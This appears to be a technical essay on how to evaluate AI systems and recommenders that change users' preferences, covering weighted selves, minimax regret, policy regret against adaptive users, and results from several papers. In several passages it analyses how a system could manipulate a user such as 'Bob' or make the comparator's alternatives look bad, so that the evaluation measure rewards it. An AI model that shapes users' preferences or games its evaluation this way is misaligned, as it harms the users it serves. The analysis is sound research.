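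An evaluator therefore has to learn the person's weights as well as their values, and an AI system might influence both. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the weighted scores favour it under the person's weights both before and after the nudge. If the person hasn't chosen any weights, he wants strong evidence that they would choose ones that favour the nudge. He objects to governments shaping people's goals without such evidence, and suggests the objection may also apply to others with great power over someone's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people could be one of them.

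### The scale, and who gets counted

The weights mean little unless the selves' values are on a common scale. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She currently values the police career at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value the police career at 10 and conservation at 1. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change.

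Suppose she ignores her past self and gives her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α. The police career scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. But doubling all of a self's scores, or adding 100 to them, leaves that self's preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. The two selves' scores therefore need to be put on a matching scale before they are combined, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures need to be converted before they are averaged.

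One proposal is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. If Bob's rewards were rescaled this way at each step and judged by his current preferences, always influencing him would earn 0 at the first step and 1 at each later step, while doing nothing would earn 1 at every step. Doing nothing would then win over any number of steps, whereas with the original numbers influence won from three steps onward. Pettigrew rejects the proposal because it lets imagination change how much someone values an ordinary pleasure. A man who imagined a new and worse form of torture would value a lemon ice cream more, because it would now be further from his worst outcome.

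Another idea is to find two outcomes that the person values as much as before. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she used to. But each uᵢ scores a whole life, including a career, and she now values every life in the police more than she did. The amount by which she prefers a life with chocolate to the same life with vanilla may have stayed the same, but this fixes only the size of one unit, not where zero lies.

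In Pettigrew's own solution, people compare how much their value for an option has changed with how much they used to prefer one option to another. For example, Aneri might judge that her value for a life in the police with chocolate ice cream has risen by exactly as much as she used to prefer that life to the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgments fix the unit and the zero. But these judgments depend on Aneri remembering her old values accurately, and a system that changed those values might also have changed her memory of them.

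Where we set the zero matters because Aneri's choice determines which selves will exist. If we subtract 6 from both of the later police officer's values, they become 4 and −5. She still prefers her career by 9 points, but the police option now scores 3α + 4(1 − α), which is below 5 whatever the weights. If we subtracted 6 from the values of a self who exists under both options with the same weight, both totals would fall equally and the decision would stay the same. But the police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so changing her zero changes only one total.

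An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by letting every reachable preference state score every policy, as in the student's table, so that the scores need only a common unit. But preferences the user will never hold then keep the weight the evaluator gave them, whatever the system does. If only the selves who come to exist count, the system helps determine which selves count. Pettigrew adds that making the weights sum to 1 is questionable when some histories contain more selves than others. He compares this to the weakness of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being and so can treat adding someone with a good but below-average life as a loss.

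### Limiting the largest regret

Rather than choose weights, an evaluator could try to make sure that no preference state has too much to regret. Each state θ has its own regret,

Regret_θ(π) = max_π′ EU_θ(π′) − EU_θ(π),

and the rule, known as minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret across the states is smallest. For the student, the figures are:

| Policy | Regret by original preferences | Regret by praise-seeking preferences | Largest | Average |
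|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Teach | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Flatter | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Flatter with probability 3/7, otherwise teach | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 |

If policies can't be random, teaching has the smallest worst-case regret. If they can, the best policy by this measure is to flatter her about 43% of the time, since any change would increase one of the regrets. Equal weights would instead favour teaching every time.

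This compromise seems less reasonable when we apply it to Bob. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both Bobs, while influence is worth −100 to natural Bob and 100 to influenced Bob. If the system influences him with probability p at each step, natural Bob's regret is 100p per step and influenced Bob's is 100(1 − p). The larger regret is smallest at p = 1/2, so the rule recommends influencing Bob half the time. With the values used earlier, where natural Bob rates inaction at 10 and influenced Bob rates it at −100, the regrets are 110p and 200(1 − p), and the recommended probability rises to about 65%. If the system had to either always or never influence him, the rule would recommend always influencing him.

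The rule gives these answers because both preference states have equal authority. Influenced Bob's possible disappointment counts against leaving natural Bob alone, even though natural Bob would then never become influenced Bob. The rule also needs a common unit for the two states' rewards. If influenced Bob's rewards were ten times larger, the recommended probability would be about 95%.

Applying unambiguous desirability before minimax regret would protect Bob, since it would rule out every policy except inaction in his case. The student's 43% mixture would still be allowed because it is within the 62.5% limit. But the evaluator would then need a baseline for inaction as well as a common unit.

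### When to report the whole list

All these calculations start from a list with one regret for each preference state. The evaluator can report the list itself, and should do so when the preference states rank the policies differently and nobody can justify the weights or the common scale. A single number can hide which preferences a policy serves badly. For example, teaching has an average regret of 3, all of it from the praise-seeking preferences, but a policy with a regret of 3 under each set of preferences would have the same average. Adding up several scores in a simulation without mentioning weights still gives each score a weight of 1, which also needs to be justified.

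An evaluator can also use a list to compare some policies without choosing weights. Teaching has less regret than doing nothing by both of the student's preference states, so it is better whatever weights they get. The comparison between teaching and flattery does depend on the weights, but the evaluator can report that teaching is better if the student's original preferences get more than 3/7 of the weight. Readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 3/7.

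For Bob, the list should also mark which preferences the system would have to create. With the original rewards, doing nothing has a regret of 0 by his natural preferences and 200 per step by his influenced ones, while always influencing him has regrets of 110 and 0. Someone who sees only the largest regret for each policy, 200 and 110, might conclude that influencing Bob is safer.

A single number can replace a list of scores, one for each preference state, when every state ranks the policies the same way and the evaluator needs only the ranking, or when the user chose the weights and scale before the system could affect them. Training usually needs a single number too, because an optimiser needs a way to choose between two policies when the list favours neither. Developers can still publish the list alongside the number they trained on, so that others can check whether different weights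 would have favoured a different system.

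## Choosing the comparison: policy regret against a user who reacts

After settling whose preferences to use, an evaluator still has to score the comparator, a policy that the system didn't follow. This was easy for Bob and the student, because the examples specified how they would react to every policy. A real system runs only once, so its record shows only how the user reacted to the choices it made. The evaluator can score the comparator either on those reactions or on the reactions the comparator would have produced.

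### Two ways to score a comparator

Arora and colleagues represent the user by a sequence of functions r₁, r₂, … Each rₜ takes all the system's actions so far, x₁ to xₜ, and returns a reward between 0 and 1. Theorists call the source of these rewards an adversary, even when it isn't hostile. An adversary is oblivious if each reward depends only on the current action, and adaptive if earlier actions can affect it too. A user whose preferences respond to the system is therefore an adaptive adversary.

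Let C be the set of comparators, each of which is a sequence of actions y₁ to y_T. In terms of rewards, the two measures are:

- Ordinary regret = max over y in C of E[ Σₜ ( rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) ) ]
- Policy regret = max over y in C of Σₜ rₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) − E[ Σₜ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) ]

The expectation covers any random choices the system makes. In most of the theory, C contains only constant sequences, which repeat one action throughout.

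The formulas differ only in the history they use for the comparator. Suppose the service shows Ana only sport for a month and makes her a fan, which scores 23.5 by her tastes on each evening. The comparator is showing her cooking every evening. Ordinary regret scores cooking by the tastes of the Ana who has been watching sport, which gives 0.8 on five evenings and 0.3 on the other twenty-five. The total is 11.5, 12 points below the service. Under policy regret, Ana has watched only cooking, so the comparator scores 24, half a point above the service.

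### Making the alternatives look bad

Under ordinary regret, a system can reduce its regret by earning more or by reducing what the comparator earns. Arora and colleagues describe a learner that finds an action that always leads the adversary to make every option as bad as possible in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, its regret stops growing. A system can't reduce the comparator's earnings under policy regret, because the comparator's total doesn't depend on anything the system did.

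Suppose a helpful reply from a support chatbot is worth 0.8 to a customer and a rude one is worth 0. After a rude reply, the customer is so annoyed that the next reply is worth 0 whatever it contains. A chatbot that is rude 1,000 times in a row earns nothing. Its ordinary regret is 0.8, because a helpful reply would have earned 0.8 in the first round and nothing in any later round. Its policy regret is 800, because a chatbot that had been helpful throughout would have earned 0.8 every time.

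This can happen without the chatbot intending it, because a developer who tests many versions and keeps the one with the lowest ordinary regret could select the rude one by accident.

### A first action that can't be undone

Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, some adaptive adversary makes the algorithm's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

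The proof uses an action y that the algorithm has some probability p of choosing in the first round. The adversary gives a reward of 1 in the first round whatever the algorithm does. Every later reward is 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise, so nothing the algorithm does after the first round affects its rewards.

With probability p, the algorithm therefore loses 1 point in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Repeating any action other than y would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). An algorithm with three actions must give at least one of them a probability of a third or more. The adversary can use that action as y, so the policy regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 333. The ordinary regret is zero because, after the first action fixes the rewards, all actions earn the same in every later round.

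A user's reaction can be irreversible. For example, someone might ask a new assistant about a medicine, get a dangerous answer and never trust it again. Even if the assistant learns from the mistake, it can't regain that person's trust. Ordinary regret doesn't count the years of lost usefulness, because no answer would have helped once the trust was gone.

The theorem concerns a system that starts without knowing which first action is harmful, and it rules out learning this safely by trial and error on a single person. It doesn't show that every irreversible change is unavoidable. If earlier users reacted badly to an answer, a company can avoid giving it to the next user.

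An adversary can also cause linear policy regret without punishing a past action forever. EXP3 is a standard bandit algorithm that raises the probability of actions that have done well. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it. EXP3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and incurs the resulting loss forever. If it had stuck to one action, the copied calculations would have given that action a steadily lower probability, and so a lower loss. A user who tires of whatever a service seems to promote most would behave a little like this.

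### Users with limited memory

These results don't rule out a guarantee if the user eventually forgets. An adversary is m-memory-bounded if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0. Bob has m = 1, because his state at each step depends only on whether the system influenced him at the step before. Ana has no finite m, since five evenings of sport in a row make her a fan for good. The reward functions may still change over time for reasons other than the system's actions, so a memory-bounded user's tastes can drift.

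For memory-bounded users, Arora and colleagues convert an algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. The method is called mini-batching, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action.
3. Repeat that action for the whole batch.
4. Give the original algorithm the average reward from the batch, as though the batch had been a single round.

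If the original algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new algorithm's policy regret against any constant action is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ.

To see why, suppose the comparator always plays y. In each batch, ordinary regret is calculated as if the system had switched to y at the start of the batch, after a history of other actions. For the first m rounds, the user may still be reacting to those other actions, so the reward calculated this way can differ from the comparator's true reward by up to 1 per round. After m rounds, the user remembers only y, so the two rewards are equal and the two kinds of regret agree.

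The term T × m/τ counts those first m rounds in all T/τ batches. The term τ × R(T/τ) is the original algorithm's regret, multiplied by τ because each of its rounds now lasts τ real rounds. The final τ covers any rounds left over after the last full batch.

Suppose that T is 1,000,000, R(J) is √J with constants ignored, and m is 1. The bound depends on the size of the batches:

| Rounds per batch | Regret from learning | Regret from users still adjusting | Leftover rounds | Total |
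|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 10 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,623 |

With short batches, the user is still reacting to the previous batch for a larger share of the rounds, while long batches give the algorithm few chances to learn. With 100 rounds per batch, these two sources of regret are equal, and the policy regret is of order 10,000, or T^(2/3). The original algorithm's ordinary regret would have been of order 1,000. With the constants included, the bound for EXP3 with three actions and m = 1 is about 57,000, plus smaller terms.

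The algorithm doesn't need m as an input, although the bound grows with m. A developer who knows m can leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the average, so that the algorithm learns only from a user who has already adjusted. The method also extends to comparators that change action a fixed number of times, provided the original algorithm can compete with them.

For a single person, the guarantee is weak until they have used the service for a long time. At 500 short videos a day, a million rounds take about five and a half years. Over thirty evenings in batches of three, the same formula bounds regret at 22.5, when the largest possible regret is 30. Each batch also repeats one action many times, so a service that follows the method has to show someone 100 sports videos in a row to find out how watching sport continually would affect them.

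### Why learning from one reaction at a time is slow

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no algorithm can improve on the growth of mini-batching's regret with T by more than logarithmic factors. The paper studied a system that incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. A user who has to readjust each time an assistant changes its style causes a similar loss and has a memory of one round.

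In their construction, one action is always slightly better than the rest, but the rewards of all the actions rise and fall together at random. The system sees only the reward of the action it takes. While it stays with that action, a high reward could mean that the action is best or just that all the rewards are currently high. To tell which, it has to switch and see whether the reward jumps.

With a million rounds, the best action's advantage is about 0.01 per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding that action takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which add about 10,000 to the total loss. A system that doesn't search for it loses about 0.01 in each of the million rounds, which also totals about 10,000.

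If the random movement were independent from round to round, the system could average it out and compare the actions with hardly any switching. An ordinary random walk would drift outside the allowed range of rewards. Dekel and colleagues designed a walk that takes steps on many time scales, which keeps the rewards in range and gives the system very little information about which action is better each time it switches.

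The result is about how regret grows with the number of rounds, T, and the explicit minimum it proves is small. For two actions and a million rounds, that minimum is only about 6, because the formula divides by 100 times the logarithm of T.

A system that saw the rewards of all the actions in every round could have much lower regret, of order √T, even with switching costs. For Ana's service, this would mean learning each evening what she would have thought of all three kinds of video. Seeing the rewards of only some other actions helps less. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2019) studies this case, in which each action also reveals the rewards of certain related actions. Its regret bound depends on the size of the smallest set of actions that together reveal all the others, rather than on the total number of actions. But unless every action reveals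 every other, the regret still grows like T^(2/3).

### When low regret by one measure means high regret by the other

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that keeping either policy regret or ordinary regret low can force the other to be high, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of ordinary regret.

Their example is like an email program with two layouts. If the user has seen the same layout twice in a row, seeing it again is worth 0.5, while the other layout is a pleasant surprise worth 0.9. If the last two layouts were different, the user is confused and either layout is worth 0.

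A program that never changes its layout earns 500 over 1,000 rounds, ignoring the first two. Its policy regret is 0 because no constant choice could have earned more. Its ordinary regret is 400 because in every round the other layout would have been a surprise worth 0.9. A program that changes its layout every round earns nothing, so its policy regret is 500. Its ordinary regret is 0 because its user is permanently lost and neither layout would have helped.

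In the original example, the surprise is worth 1 instead of 0.9. A program that shows each layout twice before changing then averages 0.5 per round and has no regret by either measure. At 0.9, the same program averages 0.45, and every program has regret that grows in proportion to T by at least one of the two measures.

Ordinary regret penalises the sensible program here because it counts the benefit of a surprise in every round, even though a new layout is surprising only if the layout hasn't changed recently. An evaluator who wants both ordinary regret and policy regret to be low may be asking for something impossible.

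The conflict disappears in some games between two self-interested players. The 2018 paper shows that if both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both will also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if replacing the other player's last m actions would hardly change its behaviour, so it makes little difference which history the evaluator gives the comparator. For EXP3, the changes in its probabilities add up to at most about m√T over T rounds. With m = 5 and a million rounds, that is 5,000, or an average of 0.005 per round.

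This is less reassuring when influence is slow. To handle players with long memories, the 2018 paper defines a version of policy regret that replaces only the last m actions and leaves the older history unchanged. Suppose each evening of sport permanently raised its worth to Ana by 0.0005. Five evenings would add 0.0025, but a thousand would add 0.5. A comparator that replaced only the last five evenings would be scored by preferences that the service had already been changing for years.

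In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that the 2018 guarantees allow opponents to respond only weakly to recent events. They also object to comparators that repeat one action regardless of what happens. Their alternative, repeated policy regret, compares the system with strategies that can react to the other player and change over time.

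They illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, each player gets 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who follow it always cooperate, but each one's ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against a cooperating partner would have scored higher in every round. Repeated policy regret takes into account the retaliation that would have followed, and by this measure tit-for-tat's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

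For a recommender, the comparator could be a strategy such as "ask Ana each month what she wants, then show that", which no constant sequence can represent.

Liu and colleagues also show why the effects of a system's past actions may not fade even when a user has a short memory. Suppose a user keeps their notification settings as they were the day before. They need to remember only one day, but a prompt that persuaded them to turn notifications on in the first week could still be affecting them years later, because each day's setting is copied from the last. This user's memory is therefore unbounded when measured by how long the system's actions can affect them.

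They therefore assume that the influence of the distant past shrinks exponentially. If two histories match in the last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, nine shared rounds bring the probabilities to within about 0.1% of each other. Repeated policy regret can be sublinear only if the opponent and the comparator both have somewhat imperfect memory and the comparator's strategy does not change too quickly.

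### Users with situations and hidden states

In all of these models, the system chooses from the same few actions every round, but an assistant that helps with a long task faces a new situation after each reply. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to this case. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with two decision-makers, here the system and an opponent, whose actions jointly determine the reward and the next state. Each episode has H steps and S possible states, and the system has A actions. Before each episode, the opponent picks a policy in response to the system's present and past policies.

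The amount that the system must lose depends on how orderly the opponent's responses are:

| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | Grows in proportion to T |
| Limited memory, but responds by a rule that can change between episodes | Can grow exponentially with the length of an episode |
| Limited memory and a fixed rule | At least of order A^(HS), or T if that is smaller |
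| Limited memory and a fixed, consistent rule | Of order √T |

The system could follow A^(HS) different policies. With two actions, ten states and five steps, that is about 10^15, far more than it would have time to try. It might have to try them all because a fixed rule for how the user responds can still be arbitrary, so two policies that differ in a single state could provoke completely different responses.

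If two policies treat a certain state at a certain step identically, a consistent opponent behaves identically there too. Nguyen-Tang and Arora think this is natural for an opponent with its own interests, but it is less obviously true of people. Someone who catches an assistant inventing a legal case may stop believing its cooking advice, even though that advice is as good as before.

The √T rate is better than the T^(2/3) rate that Dekel and colleagues showed to be unavoidable for bandits. The results are compatible because their proof uses rewards that keep shifting, whereas here the reward function and the opponent's rule stay fixed.

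In these games the system can see what state it is in. It can't see a user's preferences directly, so a model with hidden states is closer to the problem. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gets policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when neither side observes the state fully. The main conditions are:

- The opponent follows a fixed rule that depends on the system's last m policies.
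- Its response changes smoothly, so a small change in the system's policy can't provoke a large reaction.
- A short run of observations is enough to distinguish different ways in which the hidden state might behave.
- The true model is among those the system considers.

No algorithm can improve on √T even when the states are fully visible and the opponent never reacts at all.

Arora's algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It follows this policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes and ignores the data from them, so that the opponent can finish reacting to the previous policy. It then collects data for a limited number of episodes, stopping early if the data contradict the model. The limit doubles each time (2, 4, 8 and so on), so a million episodes need only about twenty planned policy changes.

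The method also works when memory fades gradually. If the weight of each past policy shrinks by a factor γ per episode, the warm-up lasts about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. When T is one million episodes, this is about 146 for γ = 0.9 and about 1,450 for γ = 0.99. The algorithm ignores the data from these episodes, but the user still experiences them, and they count toward the regret.

Arora distinguishes what a system could learn in principle from what it could compute. Planning with hidden states is extremely hard even when the model is known, so the guarantee doesn't give a practical algorithm for large problems.

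Both Markov-game models also start each episode afresh, with only the opponent's limited memory carrying over. This suits a series of board games better than a relationship with a person, whose changed preferences persist from one conversation to the next. To apply either guarantee, an evaluator would have to assume that the system's influence wears off.

### Bob over three steps

We can now compare the two measures on Bob. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in both states, and influence is worth −100 to natural Bob and 100 to influenced Bob. He starts in the natural state, and his current preferences determine the score. The comparators are the two constant policies.

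| Policy | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always influence | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Ordinary regret compares the system that does nothing with one that influences Bob at every step, as if Bob would stay natural throughout. Influencing him would then be worth −100 at each step, or −300 in all, so doing nothing has no regret. Policy regret accounts for how the first exposure would have changed him. He would have valued that exposure at −100 and the next two at 100 each, for a total of 100, so doing nothing has a policy regret of 100.

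The system that always influences Bob has a regret of 0 on both measures, because its total of 100 is the best that either constant policy could have earned, whichever history the evaluator uses. With Bob's original values, ordinary regret is again 0 for both systems, and policy regret is 0 for influence and 70 for inaction.

Leaving Bob alone even scores better under ordinary regret if the comparator may change its action at each step. On the history of the system that always influenced him, the best comparator does nothing at the first step and influences him at the other two, earning 0 + 100 + 100 = 200. That system now has an ordinary regret of 100, while inaction still has 0. But the reason is a bad one, because the comparator is credited with influenced Bob's approval at the second step without having influenced him at the first. In reality it would have earned 0 − 100 + 100 = 0.

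So policy regret accounts correctly for Bob's reactions, and as a result it favors manipulating him. Accounting for reactions is useful in other cases, such as the reader who values clickbait at 8 and news at 5 while trusting the service, but values clickbait at 0 and news at 1 after the first piece of clickbait. Over three steps, clickbait throughout earns 8 and news throughout earns 15. Measured against constant policies, ordinary regret is 0 for clickbait and 9 for news. News scores 9 because the comparison assumes the reader would still trust the service, and so value clickbait at 8, all three times. Policy regret is 7 for clickbait and 0 for news.

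The two cases differ because of the preferences used to judge them. Judged by their current preferences, the reader ends up worse off after being influenced, and Bob ends up better off. Calculating policy regret only involves working out what those preferences would have been under each policy and adding up the scores.

Each further step adds 100 to the policy regret for leaving Bob alone, so an algorithm that guarantees sublinear policy regret must learn to influence him almost all the time. Mini-batching offers this guarantee because Bob's memory is only one step long. Influencing natural Bob for a single step gives a reward of −100, which discourages the system from continuing, but influencing him for a batch of 100 steps gives an average reward of 98.

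The earlier bound limits how often the system would leave Bob alone. If we rescale the rewards so that −100 becomes 0, 0 becomes 0.5 and 100 becomes 1, the expected policy regret over a million steps in batches of 100 is at most about 20,100, again ignoring constants. Each step of doing nothing adds 0.5 to the regret, so the system can leave Bob alone for only about 40,000 steps, or 4% of the time.

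An evaluator who used natural Bob's preferences throughout would get the opposite result by either measure, since natural Bob's rating of an action doesn't depend on what came before it. If the same mini-batching algorithm could get natural Bob's ratings, it would learn to leave him alone. But once the system has influenced him, only influenced Bob is available to rate its actions.

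## Comparisons that can be matched when users adapt

The guarantees for policy regret assumed that users soon forget what the system did. For users whose tastes build up over thousands of choices, some theorists have instead compared the system only with policies it has some chance of matching.

### A user who picks from a menu

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a platform that offers a menu and lets the user choose. The catalogue has n items, and each round has four steps:

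1. The platform shows k of the n items.
2. The user picks one. Every item has a score, and the chance of picking an item is its score divided by the total score of the menu.
3. The platform collects a reward for the picked item, such as advertising revenue. The reward for each item can change in any way from round to round.
4. The pick enters the user's record v, which gives the share of past picks that went to each item. The scores for the next round depend on the new record.

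The preference model is the rule that turns a record into scores, and the platform doesn't know it at first. The model can describe a "rabbit hole", in which picking some items raises their scores and lowers the scores of others. All past picks count equally, so after 1,000 rounds one more pick hardly changes the record.

### Two comparators that are too strong

Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret against the best fixed menu, or the best fixed lottery over menus, when that menu or lottery is scored on the picks it would have led to. This holds even if the algorithm is given the exact preference model.

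Their argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a podcast app shows two of three kinds of podcast, and a listener's scores are:

- Comedy: 0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − history's share of past picks)
- History: 0.1 + 0.8 × history's share
- Science: 0.1 + 0.8 × science's share

If the app always shows comedy and history, the listener picks each about half the time. The same is true if it always shows history and science.

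For the first 1,000 rounds, advertisers pay the app 1 for every comedy or history pick and nothing for science. In the last 500 rounds, either no pick pays anything, or science pays 10, history pays nothing and each comedy pick costs the app 10. The app can't tell in advance which will happen.

| Menus shown | Total if nothing pays later | Total if science pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy and history throughout | 1,000 | −1,500 |
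| History and science throughout | 500 | 3,000 |
| Comedy and history, then history and science | 1,000 | about 1,940 |

To keep its regret low in case nothing earns a reward later, the app has to show comedy and history in nearly all of the first 1,000 rounds. By then science has no share of the listener's record. Its score is 0.1 and history's is 0.5, so the listener picks science from a menu of the two only one time in six. The score rises as the picks accumulate, but over 500 rounds science gets only about 94 picks. Science would have got 250 if the app had shown it with history from the start. The app's regret is therefore at least 1,060, and it doubles if both periods are twice as long.

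Nothing the app did is permanent, unlike the first action in the proof by Arora and colleagues, but the run ends before new picks can dilute the old ones.

Agarwal and Brown also rule out a comparator that fixes the picks instead of the menus. Starting from an even record of past picks, a platform may be able to get half of the picks for one item and half for another. In their example, one of these items earns reward during the first half of the run and the other during the second half, and the more often the user has picked the early item, the less they like the late one. If the platform kept to the even split, then by halfway through the user would pick the late item at most about a third of the time, whatever else was on the menu. The comparator is still credited with half, so, like the comparator in ordinary regret, it is credited with rewards from a user whose preferences its own choices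 would have changed.

### Picks that the platform can always produce

Agarwal and Brown's alternative is to compare the platform only with distributions of picks that it could produce whatever the user's record. Let IRD(v) be the set of distributions that some lottery over menus would produce in a user with record v. The new comparator class is the intersection of these sets:

EIRD = ⋂ᵥ IRD(v).

The letters stand for "everywhere instantaneously realizable distributions".

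Suppose an app has ten podcasts, shows two at a time and is meant to give each one 10% of the picks. If the listener scores one podcast at 0.2 and the rest at 1, the app can put the unpopular podcast in 60% of its menus, next to a random other one, and show two random others the rest of the time. The listener picks the unpopular podcast one time in six when it is shown, so it gets 10% of all picks. If the listener later comes to like all ten equally, the app can show random pairs, and each podcast still gets 10%. The app couldn't give the unpopular podcast 20% of the picks while the listener scores it at 0.2, because the listener would pick it only one time in six even if it were in every menu.

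Using a fixed distribution of picks as the comparator removes the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret. As long as the rewards don't react to the user's record, that distribution earns the same total on the record the platform produced as on the one the comparator would have produced.

EIRD also favours variety. If no score ever falls below some minimum λ, it contains an even split over any sufficiently large group of items. With 1,000 items, menus of five and λ = 0.1, any group of 250 is large enough. Mixtures of these splits can approximate any distribution with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the picks are spread. A platform already committed to diverse recommendations therefore loses little by using this comparator. However, the minimum score the theorem requires rises exponentially as the approximation gets closer. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for diversity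 in its own right, because diversity keeps the platform away from consumption patterns that are hard to reverse.

### What the guarantee requires

Their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, against the best distribution that is both in EIRD and diverse enough. If constant factors are also ignored, the regret is about 32,000 over a million rounds, and halving the average regret per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. The user has to give every item a score of at least k²/n at every record, which is 0.025 for menus of five from 1,000 items.

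The preference model must also be "locally learnable", meaning that the user's behaviour near one record reveals their behaviour at all the others. The algorithm begins by showing the items picked least often until all items have been picked nearly equally often. It then measures the scores at several nearby records, fits a model to them, and uses it to choose menus while learning which picks bring high rewards. Polynomials of limited degree are locally learnable, as are some functions that rise and fall in cycles, which could describe a person who goes through phases. Functions made of separate pieces, including many neural networks, are not locally learnable.

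This assumes a lot about people, because the choices of someone who has listened to a bit of everything would have to reveal how they would choose after years of a single genre. The platform can't easily observe those later choices directly, because changing the mix of a long listening record takes many new picks. If 600 of a listener's 1,000 picks were comedy and the rest history, comedy's share can't fall to 40% until the total reaches 1,500. Each swing from 60% to 40% or back makes the record at least one and a half times as long, so ten swings lengthen it by a factor of about 58 or more. Agarwal and Brown prove that the number of rounds needed to visit many records that lie far apart grows exponentially with the number of records.

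### When old picks fade

Agarwal and Brown's later paper, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2024), lets the user's memory fade. A pick made j rounds ago counts with weight γ^j, so the record mostly reflects the last 1/(1−γ) rounds, or 100 rounds if γ is 0.99. This window grows with the length of the run, T, as T^c for some c between 0 and 1.

Regret against EIRD is then of order T^(1−c/4). When c is 1, this is T^(3/4) again, but the preference model only has to be smooth and have a minimum score of k/n, rather than be locally learnable. Smooth means that a small change in the record makes a small change in the scores. If a listener remembers 1,000 rounds out of a million, c is one half and T^(1−c/4) is about 178,000. Unlike with mini-batching, a longer memory helps here, because the record changes slowly and the platform's estimates of the scores stay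 accurate for longer.

A fading memory also lets the platform match a more demanding comparator, provided that people like items roughly in proportion to how often they have picked them. Agarwal and Brown call preferences "scale-bounded" if each score is within a factor σ of λ + (1 − λ)vᵢ, where vᵢ is the item's share of the record. The comparator can then be almost any distribution of picks, mixed with a small share φ = 4kλσ² of evenly spread ones. Regret is of order T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2), which is lowest at c = 1/2, where it is again T^(3/4). It becomes linear as c approaches 1, because the platform can no longer replace old picks in time.

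With menus of five from 1,000 items, σ = 1 and λ = 0.001, the evenly spread share φ is 2%. A listener with an even record picks each podcast on a menu of five a fifth of the time. Once 98% of the picks they remember are of one podcast, they choose it more than 99% of the time. So if one podcast always gives the highest reward, the platform can match the comparator only by steering the listener until they choose almost nothing else, which EIRD never required.

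Agarwal and Brown doubt that anyone can go much beyond EIRD without special assumptions of this sort. A distribution sustains itself if the platform can produce it in a user whose record already matches it. Even when the user's preferences are fully described and the rewards never change, finding or closely approximating the reward of the best such distribution is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every user. The proof encodes in a user's preferences the known hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. The difficulty comes from how complicated the best strategy can be, so more data about the user would not remove it.

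If memory covers only a fixed number of recent rounds, the platform may be unable to achieve low regret even against EIRD. Agarwal and Brown construct smooth preferences for which the platform's best menu depends on the exact sequence of the user's last few picks and is chosen at random for each sequence. The user keeps arriving at sequences that the platform has never seen, so regret grows in proportion to T for a number of rounds that rises faster than any fixed power of n. Scale-bounded preferences avoid this problem, and if average rewards also change only rarely, regret against the larger comparator class is of order T^(5/6).

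### The platform's reward

In both papers, the reward is whatever the platform wants from a pick. The user's preferences matter only because they determine which item the user picks. If the podcast listener made the same picks but wished they had skipped every hour of science, every number in the table would stay the same. Low regret shows that the platform earned nearly as much reward as the comparator would have, but it doesn't show that the listener is better off.

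Like Dean and Morgenstern's stationarity, the diversity requirement does not measure the user's welfare, because every item in a varied set can be dull.

An evaluator could replace the platform's revenue with the user's own valuation of each item. This fits the theory if the valuations come from the user's initial preferences or some idealized self, because those valuations don't depend on the record. If they come from the user's current preferences, which change with the record, the same distribution of picks would be worth different amounts to users with different records, and the evaluator would again have to choose between ordinary regret and policy regret.

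### Stable and optimal policies

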